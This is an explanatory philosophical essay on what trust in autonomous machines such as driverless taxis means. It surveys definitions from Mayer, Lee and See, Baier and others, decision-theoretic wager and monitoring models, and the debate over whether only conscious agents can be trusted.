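# Trust between people and autonomous machines: what it means, why it needs risk, and whether it needs a conscious agent

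## Terms of the question and the standard definitions

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and engineers study trust in autonomous machines. An autonomous machine chooses among actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include a driverless car and a chatbot that books flights. People readily say that they trust or distrust such machines, and psychologists and engineers have studied these attitudes since the 1970s. Researchers disagree about what trust means. For many psychologists, it is an attitude towards anything that acts on a person's behalf, and a well-built machine can earn it. Some philosophers hold that trust makes sense only towards someone capable of goodwill or commitment, so a person can depend on a car but cannot trust it, however safe it is.

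A passenger orders a driverless taxi late in the evening, and it drives her across the city. Anyone watching can see that she uses the car. Someone who says she also trusts it might mean that she expects it to brake for pedestrians, that she has stopped watching the road, or that she would feel betrayed, and not just unlucky, if it ran a red light. These are separate facts about her, and none of them has to be true for her to use the car. She could be riding in it because the last bus has gone.

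### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three places. In Russell Hardin's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, A trusts B to do X, where A is the trustor, B the trustee and X the task. In *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”*, de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) note rival versions with as few as one place or as many as six, but also settle on three.

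The task matters because trust rarely covers everything a trustee might do. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) gives the example of a person who trusts a medical program for medical advice but not for legal advice. The choice of trustee matters as much. The taxi passenger might trust the car to keep its lane and the operating company to maintain the brakes, but not trust the company with the record of her journeys. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust" in technology, covering both the device and its supplier. The sentence "she trusts the taxi" leaves unclear which of the two she trusts, and people who disagree about it may have different trustees in mind.

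Reliance is broader than trust. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which to rely on X to do something is "to act on the supposition that X will" do it. X may be a person, an artefact or a natural process, so a sailor can rely on the tide to peak at half past eight. A supposition is not a belief, so the passenger can doubt the car and still rely on it, because her plan for getting home supposes that it will take her there. De Fine Licht and Brülde require slightly more. On their definition, a climber relies on a rope only if she judges that it makes her safety more probable. Goldberg's definition is more permissive, and it fits the many passengers who get into a taxi without making any such judgement.

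Most philosophers think that trust involves reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else is needed. Annette Baier influentially proposed that a trustee can betray us, whereas a thing we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Exposure to harm does not seem to be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many philosophers deny that a person trusts the chair she sits on, even though she may end up on the floor. *The Problem of Trust* distinguishes trust from reliance by willingness, since circumstances can force someone to rely, but trust involves being willing to. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* questions whether trust involves reliance at all, on the ground that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. For example, a late hour and a low fare give a passenger reasons to rely on a taxi,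 but no reason to trust it.

An observer can record trusting behaviour, such as when the passenger got in, left the stop button alone and read her messages. Her attitude is harder to observe, and her behaviour is an unreliable sign of it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs), warns that researchers who measure only behaviour may wrongly infer that people trust a system. It adds that people may also claim to trust a system and then act as if they did not. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), operators with a very high workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses the term "reliance without trust" for such cases, in which people rely on a system with little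 or no trust in it.

Trustworthiness belongs to the trustee. It consists of whatever properties make trust well founded, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone actually trusts the trustee. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics and found that authors often confused trust with trustworthiness. There is also disagreement about what counts as trustworthiness. Hobbs and colleagues, who write for American space agencies, adopt a definition based on "the real competency of a system to perform functions", given the authority people have delegated to it and the possible consequences of its actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trustworthiness requires competence and willingness, and many of the theories it surveys also specify the motive from which a trustworthy person acts. A self-driving taxi can clearly be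 competent, but it is less clear whether it can be willing.

### The two definitions most used in empirical work

Experimenters need something they can measure, and most start from one of two definitions of trust. The first comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper on trust between two parties in an organisation. The second comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an engineering review of how people come to depend on autopilots, process controllers and similar equipment.

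Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will perform a particular action that matters to the trustor, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Lee and See called this the most widely used definition of trust and counted 203 citations of Mayer and colleagues' article by April 2003.

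The opening clause, about willingness to be vulnerable, presupposes that the trustor has a mind, since she has to be willing, but not that the trustee has one. Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to take a risk, not the act of taking it, so a person could trust driverless taxis and never ride in one. The expectation clause requires a prediction about a particular action, which could be as simple as whether brakes will work. But they deny that predictability is sufficient for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and that is why employees keep bad news to themselves. The clause on monitoring and control separates trust from cooperation under supervision. If a powerful manager would punish any trick, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts. This clause does not require the trustee to have a mind either.

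The words "another party" introduce a mind into the definition, because Mayer and colleagues apply it only to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". On a strict reading, this excludes the taxi unless the passenger takes it to have a will. The word "perceived" makes the condition depend on how the trustee appears to the trustor, so the same taxi meets it for a passenger who wrongly believes the taxi has a will but not for one who regards it as a clever appliance. Writers on AI tend to omit this restriction. Duenser and Douglas quote only the main sentence of the definition, as do Peters and Visser (2023) in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*.

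Mayer and colleagues also name three characteristics of a trustee on which trust depends. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles she finds acceptable. Ability applies easily to machines, but benevolence does not, since it involves wanting something. Integrity is a borderline case. A car can follow the traffic code without fail, but Mayer and colleagues count a sense of justice among the signs of integrity and say that consistency alone is not enough.

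Researchers who apply the scheme to machines have to replace benevolence and integrity with something else. Peters and Visser report a common substitution in which a system's performance corresponds to ability, while its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its makers built it for) correspond to the other two characteristics. In this version, the intentions belong to the designers rather than the machine. Hobbs and colleagues restate benevolence as the belief that the trustee will act in support of the trustor's goals, which a driverless taxi can do without wanting anything. These adaptations are reasonable for an engineer, but a questionnaire built on them no longer measures quite what Mayer and colleagues described. The three characteristics are also grounds for trust, not part of its definition, so a low score for benevolence does not by itself show that trust is absent.

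Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. By "attitude" they mean an evaluation, partly a matter of feeling, that comes between belief and intention. A person's beliefs about the car shape her attitude towards it, her attitude shapes her intention to ride, and she then rides if circumstances allow. Their definition differs from that of Mayer and colleagues mainly because the latter define trust as a "willingness", which is closer to intention. Lee and See place trust earlier in the chain because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do. For example, an operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on. A researcher who defined trust as intention or behaviour would confuse the effects of trust with the effects of these other factors.

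Lee and See's definition requires the trustor to have a mind, because trust is an attitude, but it doesn't require the trustee to have one. The goals are the trustor's own, and uncertainty and vulnerability describe her situation. Lee and See use "agent" for automation or a person that "actively interacts with the environment" on someone's behalf, so the taxi counts as an agent, while the chair doesn't because it does nothing. Since this use of "agent" includes machines, anyone who adopts the definition has already granted that people can trust them. Lee and See offer no argument against a philosopher who reserves "agent" for beings with intentions and commitments; they just use the word differently.

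### Autonomy, agency and consciousness

Lee and See wrote about automation, which they define broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Later authors often separate automation from autonomy. In the NASA definitions that Hobbs and colleagues cite, automation runs an apparatus by pre-planned instructions, and autonomy is the capacity to achieve goals "while operating independently from external control". An airport shuttle that stops at each station in turn is automated, and a taxi that finds its own way around roadworks is autonomous. Engineers commonly rate road vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human is in primary control. At level 3 the system drives in limited conditions and may prompt the human to take over, at level 4 the car may have no steering wheel or pedals, and at level 5 it can drive safely in all conditions.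 A driverless taxi confined to one district fits level 4.

The dispute over trust concerns the mind, which these definitions leave out, and it tends to conflate several distinct concepts. Intelligence is competence at difficult tasks. Agency, in a thin sense, is the selection of actions that serve a goal, and in a thicker sense it includes having intentions and being able to make commitments. A thing is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be it. Moral responsibility is being answerable for one's actions, so that others can fairly blame or praise one for them.

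Competence, conscious experience and responsibility do not always occur together. Chess programs can beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks they enjoy winning. Most people think that mice feel pain, but nobody holds mice responsible for what they do. Courts hold companies liable, though few people believe that a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. Duenser and Douglas also distinguish two senses of responsibility. If a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist, its software may be causally responsible for the collision, but on their view the developers are ethically responsible. They worry that people who perceive intentions in a machine will treat it as a moral agent, and that developers could then use the machine to avoid responsibility.

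Arguing that machines lack goodwill therefore does not establish that trust requires a conscious trustee. The sceptics Ferrario summarises say that AI systems lack the mental states and moral agency that trust requires. Reaching the conclusion about consciousness takes the further assumption that nothing can have those mental states, or be a moral agent, without having experiences. That assumption may be true, but it needs its own defence.

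### Calibration

On any definition, trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is over-trust, and it leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities is under-trust, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Researchers also apply calibration directly to reliance, since a person may rely on a system too much or too little for reasons other than trust. With well-calibrated trust, the passenger might doze on a dry road that the taxi handles well and pay attention in heavy snow if the taxi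 handles snow badly.

### How evidence bears on a definition

A definition of trust that suits one purpose may suit another badly. De Fine Licht and Brülde list eight conditions that a good definition should ideally meet. It should agree with ordinary language and with the ways in which people value trust. It should be precise, simple, easy for different observers to apply in the same way, and fit for comparing degrees of trust. It should help people make better decisions, and theories that use it should explain more than theories that do not. They think it far from certain that any single definition meets all eight. On their own definition, the trustor takes the trustee to recognise a moral responsibility. They concede that looser definitions often do better on precision and measurement, but they prefer theirs because it fits ordinary usage and explains why people blame those who let them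 down.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Surveys can show how people use the word "trust" and whether they apply it to machines. Experiments can show whether a measure based on a given definition predicts what people later do. Philosophers argue largely from cases. De Fine Licht and Brülde observe, for example, that we can rely on someone we have threatened, but it would be odd to say that we trust him. A definition that doesn't account for this oddity is incomplete. Formal models require stating exactly what the trustor stands to gain or lose. Tests of a machine show its abilities, which are evidence of its trustworthiness only if we have already decided that ability is what counts. Official documents show what regulators and standards bodies need the word for.

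An experiment alone cannot settle the matter, because any measure of trust assumes a view of what trust is. If two hundred people each took ten rides in a driverless taxi and glanced at the road half as many times on the last ride as on the first, a psychologist who follows Lee and See would probably report that trust had grown. A philosopher who thinks that trust requires goodwill in the trustee could accept the same data and say that the passengers had come to rely on the car with less monitoring. Repeating the study with more passengers would not resolve their disagreement. Agreement between measures does not help much either. De Fine Licht and Brülde cite a finding by Colquitt and colleagues (2007) that three common ways of asking about trust gave similar results, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing but does not show whether that thing is trust or confident reliance.

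Experiments can still make a definition harder to defend. If passengers resented a car that failed them much as they would resent a careless driver, anyone who says that machines can only disappoint us would have to explain that resentment. A defender of that view might reply that the passengers are confused about what a car is, or that their resentment is aimed at the company. Researchers could then ask passengers whom they blame, but deciding whether it makes sense to blame a car requires argument.

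## Why trust requires uncertainty and something to lose

Definitions of trust vary widely, but most mention risk. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues compare how psychologists, philosophers, economists and engineers use the word, and suggest that the common core is "a willingness to take risk under uncertainty". The definitions of Mayer and colleagues and of Lee and See fit this summary because both mention vulnerability, meaning exposure to a loss if the trustee fails.

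This agreement does not explain why risk belongs in the definition, since risk might only accompany trust in most of the cases people care about. One can argue that trust requires risk by removing features of the passenger's ride across the city one at a time and asking whether anyone would still need the word "trust" to describe her.

### Removing failure, loss and dependence

Suppose the taxi cannot fail and the passenger knows this. She can plan on getting home just as she plans on Tuesday following Monday. She might still say she trusts the taxi, but a listener would learn only that she knows it will get her home.

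Now suppose the taxi can fail again, but she loses nothing if it does. She has sent it round the block empty, on a free trial, and does not care whether it comes back. She may have a firm opinion about whether it will, but that opinion is a prediction, and it would be odd to call it trust. An early computational model of trust, by Marsh, has the same consequence. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) reports that Marsh multiplied an agent's general trust in another by the utility of the situation and by its importance, so the product is zero if the situation has no importance.

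Finally, suppose a crash would again do somebody serious harm, but the passenger no longer depends on the car. She has gone home with a friend and watches from her window as an empty taxi drives up the street. She may think the taxi trustworthy and intend to use it tomorrow, but nothing she is trying to do tonight depends on it.

The argument rests on how people use the word "trust", so it cannot refute someone who insists that she trusts arithmetic. It shows only that she could say "know", "predict" or "think well of" instead and mean the same thing. It also leaves open what kinds of things can be trusted, because uncertainty, possible loss and dependence are all features of the trustor's situation. People who reserve trust for conscious agents can therefore accept the argument, as can people who extend it to driverless taxis.

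Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence*, also make vulnerability part of the meaning of trust. They start from instrumental dependence, a broad relation between an agent, the person or artefact she depends on, the action it performs and the goal that this action serves. The relation covers a university that needs a phonetics teacher as well as a passenger who needs a car. It also covers people who cooperate, and since people can cooperate without trust, trust must involve something more, which they say is vulnerability. The trustor gives up reaching the goal on her own, which gives the trustee power over her, and she is more vulnerable the more she values the goal.

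They are plausibly right that trust needs vulnerability, but vulnerability does not separate trust from cooperation as neatly as they suggest. Two hostile armies exchanging prisoners on a bridge are cooperating, and each is vulnerable to a trick by the other, yet neither trusts the other. Vulnerability is therefore at most one of the things that trust adds to cooperation.

Hannibal (2022), in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, a doctoral dissertation on human-robot interaction, also uses conceptual analysis to argue that vulnerability is a precondition of trust. Designers make many robots look and behave like agents, which has encouraged researchers to speak of interpersonal trust in robots, often without asking whether the concept makes sense there. Hannibal holds that anyone who speaks this way has to identify the vulnerability involved and test for it. She also proposes an "event approach",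 on which trust emerges from interactions between a person and a robot at a particular time and place. On this approach, the question of whether people trust a robot is too vague until the researcher specifies an encounter and what someone could lose in it.

Hannibal then looked for vulnerability in an ordinary setting, shopping for clothes with a robot's help. In an interactive online survey, the robot subtly violated participants' trust in a matter of money, privacy or transparency, depending on the scenario. Participants felt vulnerable, and this feeling correlated with their ratings of trust. In a follow-up study of the privacy scenario, which added interviews, feeling vulnerable correlated only slightly with whether participants would consider dealing with the robot again. Their reasons for trusting it concerned its usefulness or entertainment value.

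These results show that even a shopping trip can involve measurable vulnerability. They cannot show that trust requires vulnerability, because every scenario contained a violation, so none tested what happens when vulnerability is absent. Adding a scenario with nothing at stake would not settle the question either, because participants who rated the robot highly might be reporting trust or only a good opinion of it. The claim that trust requires vulnerability therefore rests on the conceptual argument.

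### Risk, danger and unaccepted exposure

Trust requires choosing to risk a loss, not just being exposed to one. The sociologist Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, contrasts trust with what he calls confidence. Both are expectations that can be disappointed. A confident person does not consider alternatives. She expects politicians to try to avoid war and cars not to leave the road and hit her on a Sunday walk. She ignores these dangers because they are rare and because she would not know what else to do. For Luhmann, she trusts when she chooses one action over another even though someone may let her down, as when she buys a used car or leaves a new babysitter alone in her flat. She could avoid the risk, but only by giving up the car or the evening out. She may regret her own choice if she misplaced her trust, whereas she blames something outside herself when confidence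 fails.

This contrast depends on Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A possible disappointment is a risk if it depends on what the person herself has done, and a danger if it doesn't, however probable the harm is. The same taxi is therefore a risk to the passenger who ordered it and a danger to a pedestrian, who might suffer the worse injury if the brakes failed but did nothing to bring the car to her street. A patient whose medical records an AI system reads without her knowledge is in the pedestrian's position. She is exposed, but saying that she trusted the system would imply a decision she never made. Annette Baier's phrase "accepted vulnerability", which Ferrario quotes, expresses the same distinction.

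Luhmann thinks the boundary between confidence and trust can shift. Confidence can turn into trust when people realize they could avoid the relation, and trust can revert to confidence when they stop believing that their choices matter. He gives the example of voters who conclude that they cannot influence politics through the ballot. Anyone who takes part in the economy must have confidence in money, but needs trust to save it or to choose a particular investment. Trust in driverless taxis could likewise become confidence. While they compete with buses and human drivers, getting into one is a choice. If they replaced every other way of crossing the city, most passengers would have confidence in them much as they do in the water supply.

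How free the choice has to be is less clear. Abbass and colleagues include free will among the factors in a developed trusting relationship, meaning that no external actor has forced the decision on the trustor. A passenger who takes the taxi because the last bus has gone meets this condition, although she has few alternatives. Luhmann says people can see a visit to the doctor either as a risky choice or as unavoidable confidence in the medical system. Passengers can see the taxi ride in either way too, so on his account two passengers with the same options could differ in whether they trust the taxi, depending on how each sees her situation.

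Paul Dumouchel argues that we accept vulnerability by acting. In a passage quoted by Biccheri and colleagues, he says that we trust someone when we do something that gives that agent "power over us". Without that act, we would be less vulnerable or not vulnerable at all. This account correctly implies that the pedestrian did not trust the taxi, since nothing she did gave it power over her. It also implies that nobody can trust driverless taxis while sitting at home, whereas the definition of Mayer and colleagues allows such trust.

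### Trust as a wager

Diego Gambetta, also a sociologist, built uncertainty into his definition of trust. As Ferrario quotes him, trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent, the trustor, judges that another will perform some action. She makes this judgement before she can monitor the action, so the outcome is still uncertain to her. A passenger who can already see the car braking does not need to estimate whether it will. The action also affects what she does herself, so her estimate bears on a decision of her own. In a version that Biccheri and colleagues quote, her welfare depends on the action, which gives her something to lose.

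Gambetta's definition mentions a particular level without giving a number, and the level should depend on what is at stake. Coleman's model of 1990 shows how. It is one of several that the economist James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, reviews. Let G be the trustor's gain if the trustee comes through, L her loss if it fails, and p the probability she gives to success. She does better by relying than by declining when her expected gain exceeds her expected loss:

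pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L)

Suppose that, compared with staying where she is, a ride without a mishap would leave the passenger 20 better off and a mishap would leave her 100 worse off. She should get in only if p, the chance of a ride without a mishap, is above 100/120, or about 0.83. If she thinks that chance is 80%, she should stay put, and if she thinks it is 90%, she should ride. A larger possible loss raises the threshold. If a crash would leave her 1,000,000 worse off, she should ride only if she thinks the chance of one is below about 1 in 50,000.

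Luhmann also holds that trust is possible only where the damage may exceed the advantage, since otherwise the choice is a matter of rational calculation. In Coleman's inequality, L is greater than G exactly when the threshold is above one half, so Luhmann's condition limits trust to cases in which the trustor needs success to be more likely than not. That looks too strict as a general rule. A person who lends a stranger a cheap umbrella in the hope of a lasting friendship risks little for a large possible gain, but it is natural to say that she trusts him to return it. The condition does hold for a driverless taxi, which saves the passenger a walk but could injure her.

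A more general version of the inequality comes from Snijders and Keren, who worked with a game that David Kreps had devised. One player first decides whether to trust, and if she does, the other decides whether to honour or abuse her trust. Her utility is x if her trust is honoured, y if she does not trust, and z if her trust is abused. In James's presentation, she trusts when the probability of honour exceeds (y − z) / (x − z). The trustee's conduct can matter to her decision only if this threshold lies between 0 and 1, which it does when x > y > z. If abuse would leave her no worse off than not trusting, the threshold is zero or below and she needs no assurance. If honoured trust would leave her no better off than not trusting, no assurance could be enough. If the trustee's choice makes no difference to her, x equals z and the fraction is undefined. Removing loss therefore corresponds to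 z ≥ y, removing dependence to x = z, and removing possible failure to a probability of 1.

### When checking pays

James criticises these models because they end when the trustor declines to trust, although in practice she still has options such as insurance, litigation or monitoring. In his own model, an employer assigns a task and then either leaves the worker alone, which counts as trust, or pays to observe and verify the work.

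The taxi ride can include the same option. Suppose the passenger watches the road with a hand near the stop button. The effort and lost reading time count as a loss of 5, but she catches four out of five failures before they do any harm. A failure she catches adds no gain or loss of its own. The table shows the expected value of each option, with staying put at zero.

| Probability that the taxi succeeds | Ride without watching | Ride and watch | Best choice |
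|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −40 | −5 | Stay put |
| 0.80 | −4 | 7 | Ride and watch |
| 0.90 | 8 | 11 | Ride and watch |
| 0.99 | 18.8 | 14.6 | Ride without watching |

Watching is worthwhile when the effort it takes is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent, which is the probability of failure times the share of failures she would catch times L. With these numbers, watching is worthwhile as long as p is below about 0.94, and riding at all is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.63.

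Between 0.63 and 0.83, she should ride, but only because she can watch. She relies on the car, but it would be misleading to say that she trusts it to drive her home, since she would not get in without the stop button. Between 0.83 and 0.94, she would ride without watching if she had to, but she does better by watching. The wager alone does not determine whether she trusts the car in this range. She does if trust is the readiness to go unprotected, but not if it is the absence of checking.

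Monitoring a machine also works differently from monitoring an employee. In James's model, a worker is more likely to do the job when his employer monitors him, because she may catch him shirking and dismiss him without pay. She must therefore estimate how strongly he is tempted, and James argues that she may leave a worker of good character unchecked even when he has much to gain from shirking. Watching a car only lets the passenger catch its mistakes and does not make it drive more carefully. The prospect of being caught can still influence the company that maintains the car, so this part of the model applies to the passenger's relationship with that company.

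### Trust as a saving of effort

Some philosophers treat the connection between trust and monitoring as the key to what trust is. Mariarosaria Taddeo developed an account of "e-trust", meaning trust in digital environments and in particular between artificial agents. Most theories treat trust as a relation between two parties. Ferrario explains that for Taddeo, e-trust is a second-order property, which means that it characterises a relation the parties already have and can't exist apart from that relation, roughly as haste characterises a walk. Its effect is that of "minimising an agent's effort and commitment in the achievement of a given goal". If one program orders parts from another, for example, their dealings have more of this property when the first program accepts deliveries untested than when it tests every one. Neither program needs to have experiences or feelings to fit this description.

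Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, turn this idea into a measure meant for both people and machines. They object that Taddeo's measure depends on a threshold probability of success for trustworthiness and leaves out how much the trustor stands to gain. Their own account has three components. The first is reliance, in which the trustor pursues a goal she shares with the trustee and thinks the trustee's properties affect the chance of success. The second is planned monitoring, measured by the resources she decides at the outset to put into it. The third is the stakes, defined as pG − (1 − p)L, the same expected value that appears in Coleman's inequality. Monitoring can raise p, so they write p as a function of the amount of monitoring. This function describes how reliable the trustee appears to the trustor at each level of monitoring.

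Loi and colleagues treat trust as a property of any reliance relation with positive stakes. Trust decreases with more monitoring if the trustee's apparent reliability stays the same, and increases with higher stakes if the amount of monitoring stays the same. A passenger who rides only because someone has threatened her, and who expects the worst, does not trust the car at all, because her stakes are negative. They do not count avoiding the threatened punishment as part of G, since she would avoid it whether or not the car arrived.

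Loi and colleagues illustrate the measure with Claire, a chief executive whose team is to carry out a project that would bring in $150,000 if it succeeded and cost $100,000 if it failed. Claire thinks the team has a 60% chance of success without monitoring. She plans to spend $65,000 worth of time on supervision, which raises the chance to 86% in their simplest model. Her stakes are then 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000, or $115,000. To compute her trust, they first add up the reciprocal of the stakes over every level of monitoring from zero to the level she plans, which gives about 0.83. In one version of the formula, they then divide 1 by 1 plus that sum, which gives 0.55 on a scale where 1 is full trust. Her trust would fall to about 0.49 if she planned $90,000 of supervision, and would rise to about 0.62 if she still planned $65,000 but thought the unsupervised team had a 70% chance.

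The example also shows how much this measure differs from the wager. Without monitoring, Claire's stakes are 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000, or $50,000. Monitoring raises them by $65,000 but costs her $65,000, so she has no financial reason to prefer either plan. Yet her trust is 1 without monitoring and 0.55 with it. The measure therefore reflects something about how she chooses to deal with her team that is not included in expected profit minus the cost of supervision.

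The formula gives a result that is hard to accept when the trustor does no monitoring. The sum is then zero, so trust equals 1 for any positive stakes, and the rule that higher stakes mean more trust has no effect. A passenger who gives the taxi a 0.84 chance and one who gives it a 0.9999 chance both score full trust if neither watches the road, although the first is barely willing to get in. This matters for driverless taxis because a passenger may have no way to check. Loi and colleagues say in a footnote that their account allows for low trust when someone cannot monitor, has no alternative and doubts the trustee. But if her stakes are still slightly positive, the formula gives her full trust.

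People also monitor, or do not monitor, for reasons that have little to do with trust. Loi and colleagues describe an unreliable trustee who forgets every correction. The trustor leaves him alone because supervising him would be a waste of time. Ferrario describes a lung specialist who uses a medical AI system under hospital rules that require a series of checks. The specialist's trust can grow with his confidence in the system, even though the required checks stay the same. To infer trust from monitoring, an observer therefore needs to know why a person checks or does not check, and how much choice she has.

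### The passenger who sees no risk

If trust requires risk, it seems to disappear just when it is strongest, because a passenger who trusts a taxi completely does not think about crashing. Andras and colleagues observe that for someone who takes an autonomous car to work every day, the decision whether to trust it becomes subconscious. Frederiksen's *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, concludes that trust and risk are different ways of perceiving the social world and managing uncertainty, rather than parts of a single decision. His interviewees worked to contain risk so that they could maintain trust. On this view, someone who starts to calculate the odds of betrayal has already partly moved away from trusting.

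Marsh did not count complete trust as trust. His scale runs from −1, for total distrust, up to but not including 1. According to Abbass and colleagues, he excluded 1 because a person with blind trust does not reason about the situation, which he thought conflicted with philosophical definitions of trust. Few people would say that a child who runs into her father's arms without a thought does not trust him, so excluding complete trust is a serious drawback of Marsh's account.

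A better reply is that people can be exposed to a risk without perceiving it. The commuter who no longer thinks about crashing can still crash. Frederiksen's interviews are evidence about how trust and risk appear to people, and they are compatible with the claim that people who trust have something to lose. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not notice that their navigation system had failed, and they were more exposed because they did not see themselves as taking a chance.

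Luhmann cannot give this reply, because for him the difference between trust and confidence depends on perception. By his definition, once the commuter stops considering alternatives, she has confidence in the car rather than trust. That may describe her state of mind fairly, but it means that the car's good record gradually turns trust into something else. On Dumouchel's account, she still trusts the car, because getting into it each morning gives it power over her whether or not she thinks about it.

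It is more accurate to say that trust requires the trustor's evidence to leave failure open than to say that it requires actual exposure to failure. Suppose a taxi cannot fail, but nobody knows this, and a nervous passenger decides to ride in it anyway. She seems to trust the car as much as anyone does, and her evidence leaves failure open. The commuter's evidence does too, since a few hundred uneventful trips do not prove that the next one will be safe. Someone who knows that the taxi cannot fail does not meet this condition, as the argument by subtraction requires.

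### Trust and betting

Another problem with the wager model is that it doesn't distinguish trust from an ordinary bet with the same odds and payoffs. Suppose the passenger can bet on a fair ten-sided die, losing 100 if it comes up ten and winning 20 otherwise. The bet has the same probabilities and payoffs as an unwatched ride in a taxi with a 0.9 chance of success, and its expected value is also 8. She may sensibly take it, but nobody would say that she trusts the die. If she trusts anything, it is the person who told her the die was fair.

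Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, criticize the numerical view of trust in economics and game theory as opaque. They propose instead a structure of beliefs and goals, which requires the trustor to have a theory of the trustee's mind. A probability of 0.9 could reflect a belief that the trustee is skilled but careless, or careful but not very skilled, and the two beliefs call for different precautions. This is a good reason to examine the beliefs behind the number, but it does not by itself show that the trustee must have a mind, because a passenger can also distinguish a car with poor sensors from one with faulty brakes and adjust what she watches for.

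Trust also differs from betting in the trustor's reasons for not checking. Loi and colleagues adopt the philosopher Arnon Keren's idea that reasons for trusting someone are also reasons against monitoring him. These reasons make checking inappropriate, rather than being ordinary drawbacks to weigh against its benefits, so the trustor may properly ignore some of the evidence about whether he will let her down. A woman who has her husband followed shows that she does not trust him, even if it costs her little and she learns that he is faithful. A gambler who examines the die before she throws it shows no comparable lack of trust.

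This distinction works well for friends and spouses but less well for taxis. A passenger who stops watching the road because the car has an excellent record has a reason that concerns the car, just as a gambler who has tested a die a thousand times has a reason that concerns the die not to test it again. In both cases another check would add very little, so the decision to skip it is an ordinary weighing of effort against benefit. It would be strange to say that a passenger who watches anyway has wronged the car or treated it improperly. If trust needs reasons of Keren's kind, anyone who thinks that people can trust taxis has to explain what those reasons would be.

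Experiments on betrayal aversion suggest that people treat another person's choice differently from a chance event with the same odds and payoffs. The wager inequality contains only p, G and L, so it does not distinguish trust from a bet, which counts against using it as a definition of trust. Trust could still require uncertainty, dependence and something to lose, because necessary conditions for trust can all be met where there is no trust, as when someone bets on a die.

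## The argument that only conscious agents can be trusted

A gambler can bet on a fair die without trusting it. On agent-centred accounts, this is because trust is reliance plus an attitude that fits only agents, such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment, and a die has neither. Several philosophers hold that nobody can trust a driverless taxi either, even though it does far more than a die. Some of them say this is because the taxi is not conscious.

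### Goodwill, commitment and betrayal

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust people, she argued, is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on their habits, their fears or motives that have nothing to do with the trustor. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, but now they count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because he did not keep his hours for their sake.

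Trustworthiness takes more than goodwill. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He means well, but he has taken on more than the parents gave him to look after. She therefore treats trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one party lets another take care of something she values and leaves it some discretion about how. For example, a child sent to post a letter should bring it home if he finds the mailbox sealed. But someone who abuses this discretion can pass off the harm as an honest mistake. A driverless taxi has discretion in the limited sense that it chooses the route. It has no ill will to disguise, but a company that programmed it to take longer routes for higher fares could pass off the detours as mistakes.

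*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reports Karen Jones's (1996) view that trust combines confidence in someone's goodwill and competence with the expectation that your dependence on the person will itself move them to come through. Jones calls this attitude optimism, and it affects how the trustor interprets events. When a trusted friend is late, for example, the trustor suspects traffic before disregard. A passenger can be optimistic about a driverless taxi's driving, but she cannot sensibly expect the taxi to be moved by the thought that she is counting on it, because it has no such thought. Jones also says that various forms of reliance lie between trust and distrust, so a person who declines to trust a machine need not distrust it.

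Richard Holton (1994) objected that a person can rely on goodwill without trusting. A confidence trickster who asks a widow for a loan relies on her kindness, but he does not trust her. Holton proposed that trust involves a participant stance, which means treating the other as a person and being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, retells Holton's example of a climber who can grab either a rope or a companion's hand. Even if she thinks them equally reliable, she will feel betrayed if the companion gives his hand and then makes no effort to lift her, but not if the rope snaps.

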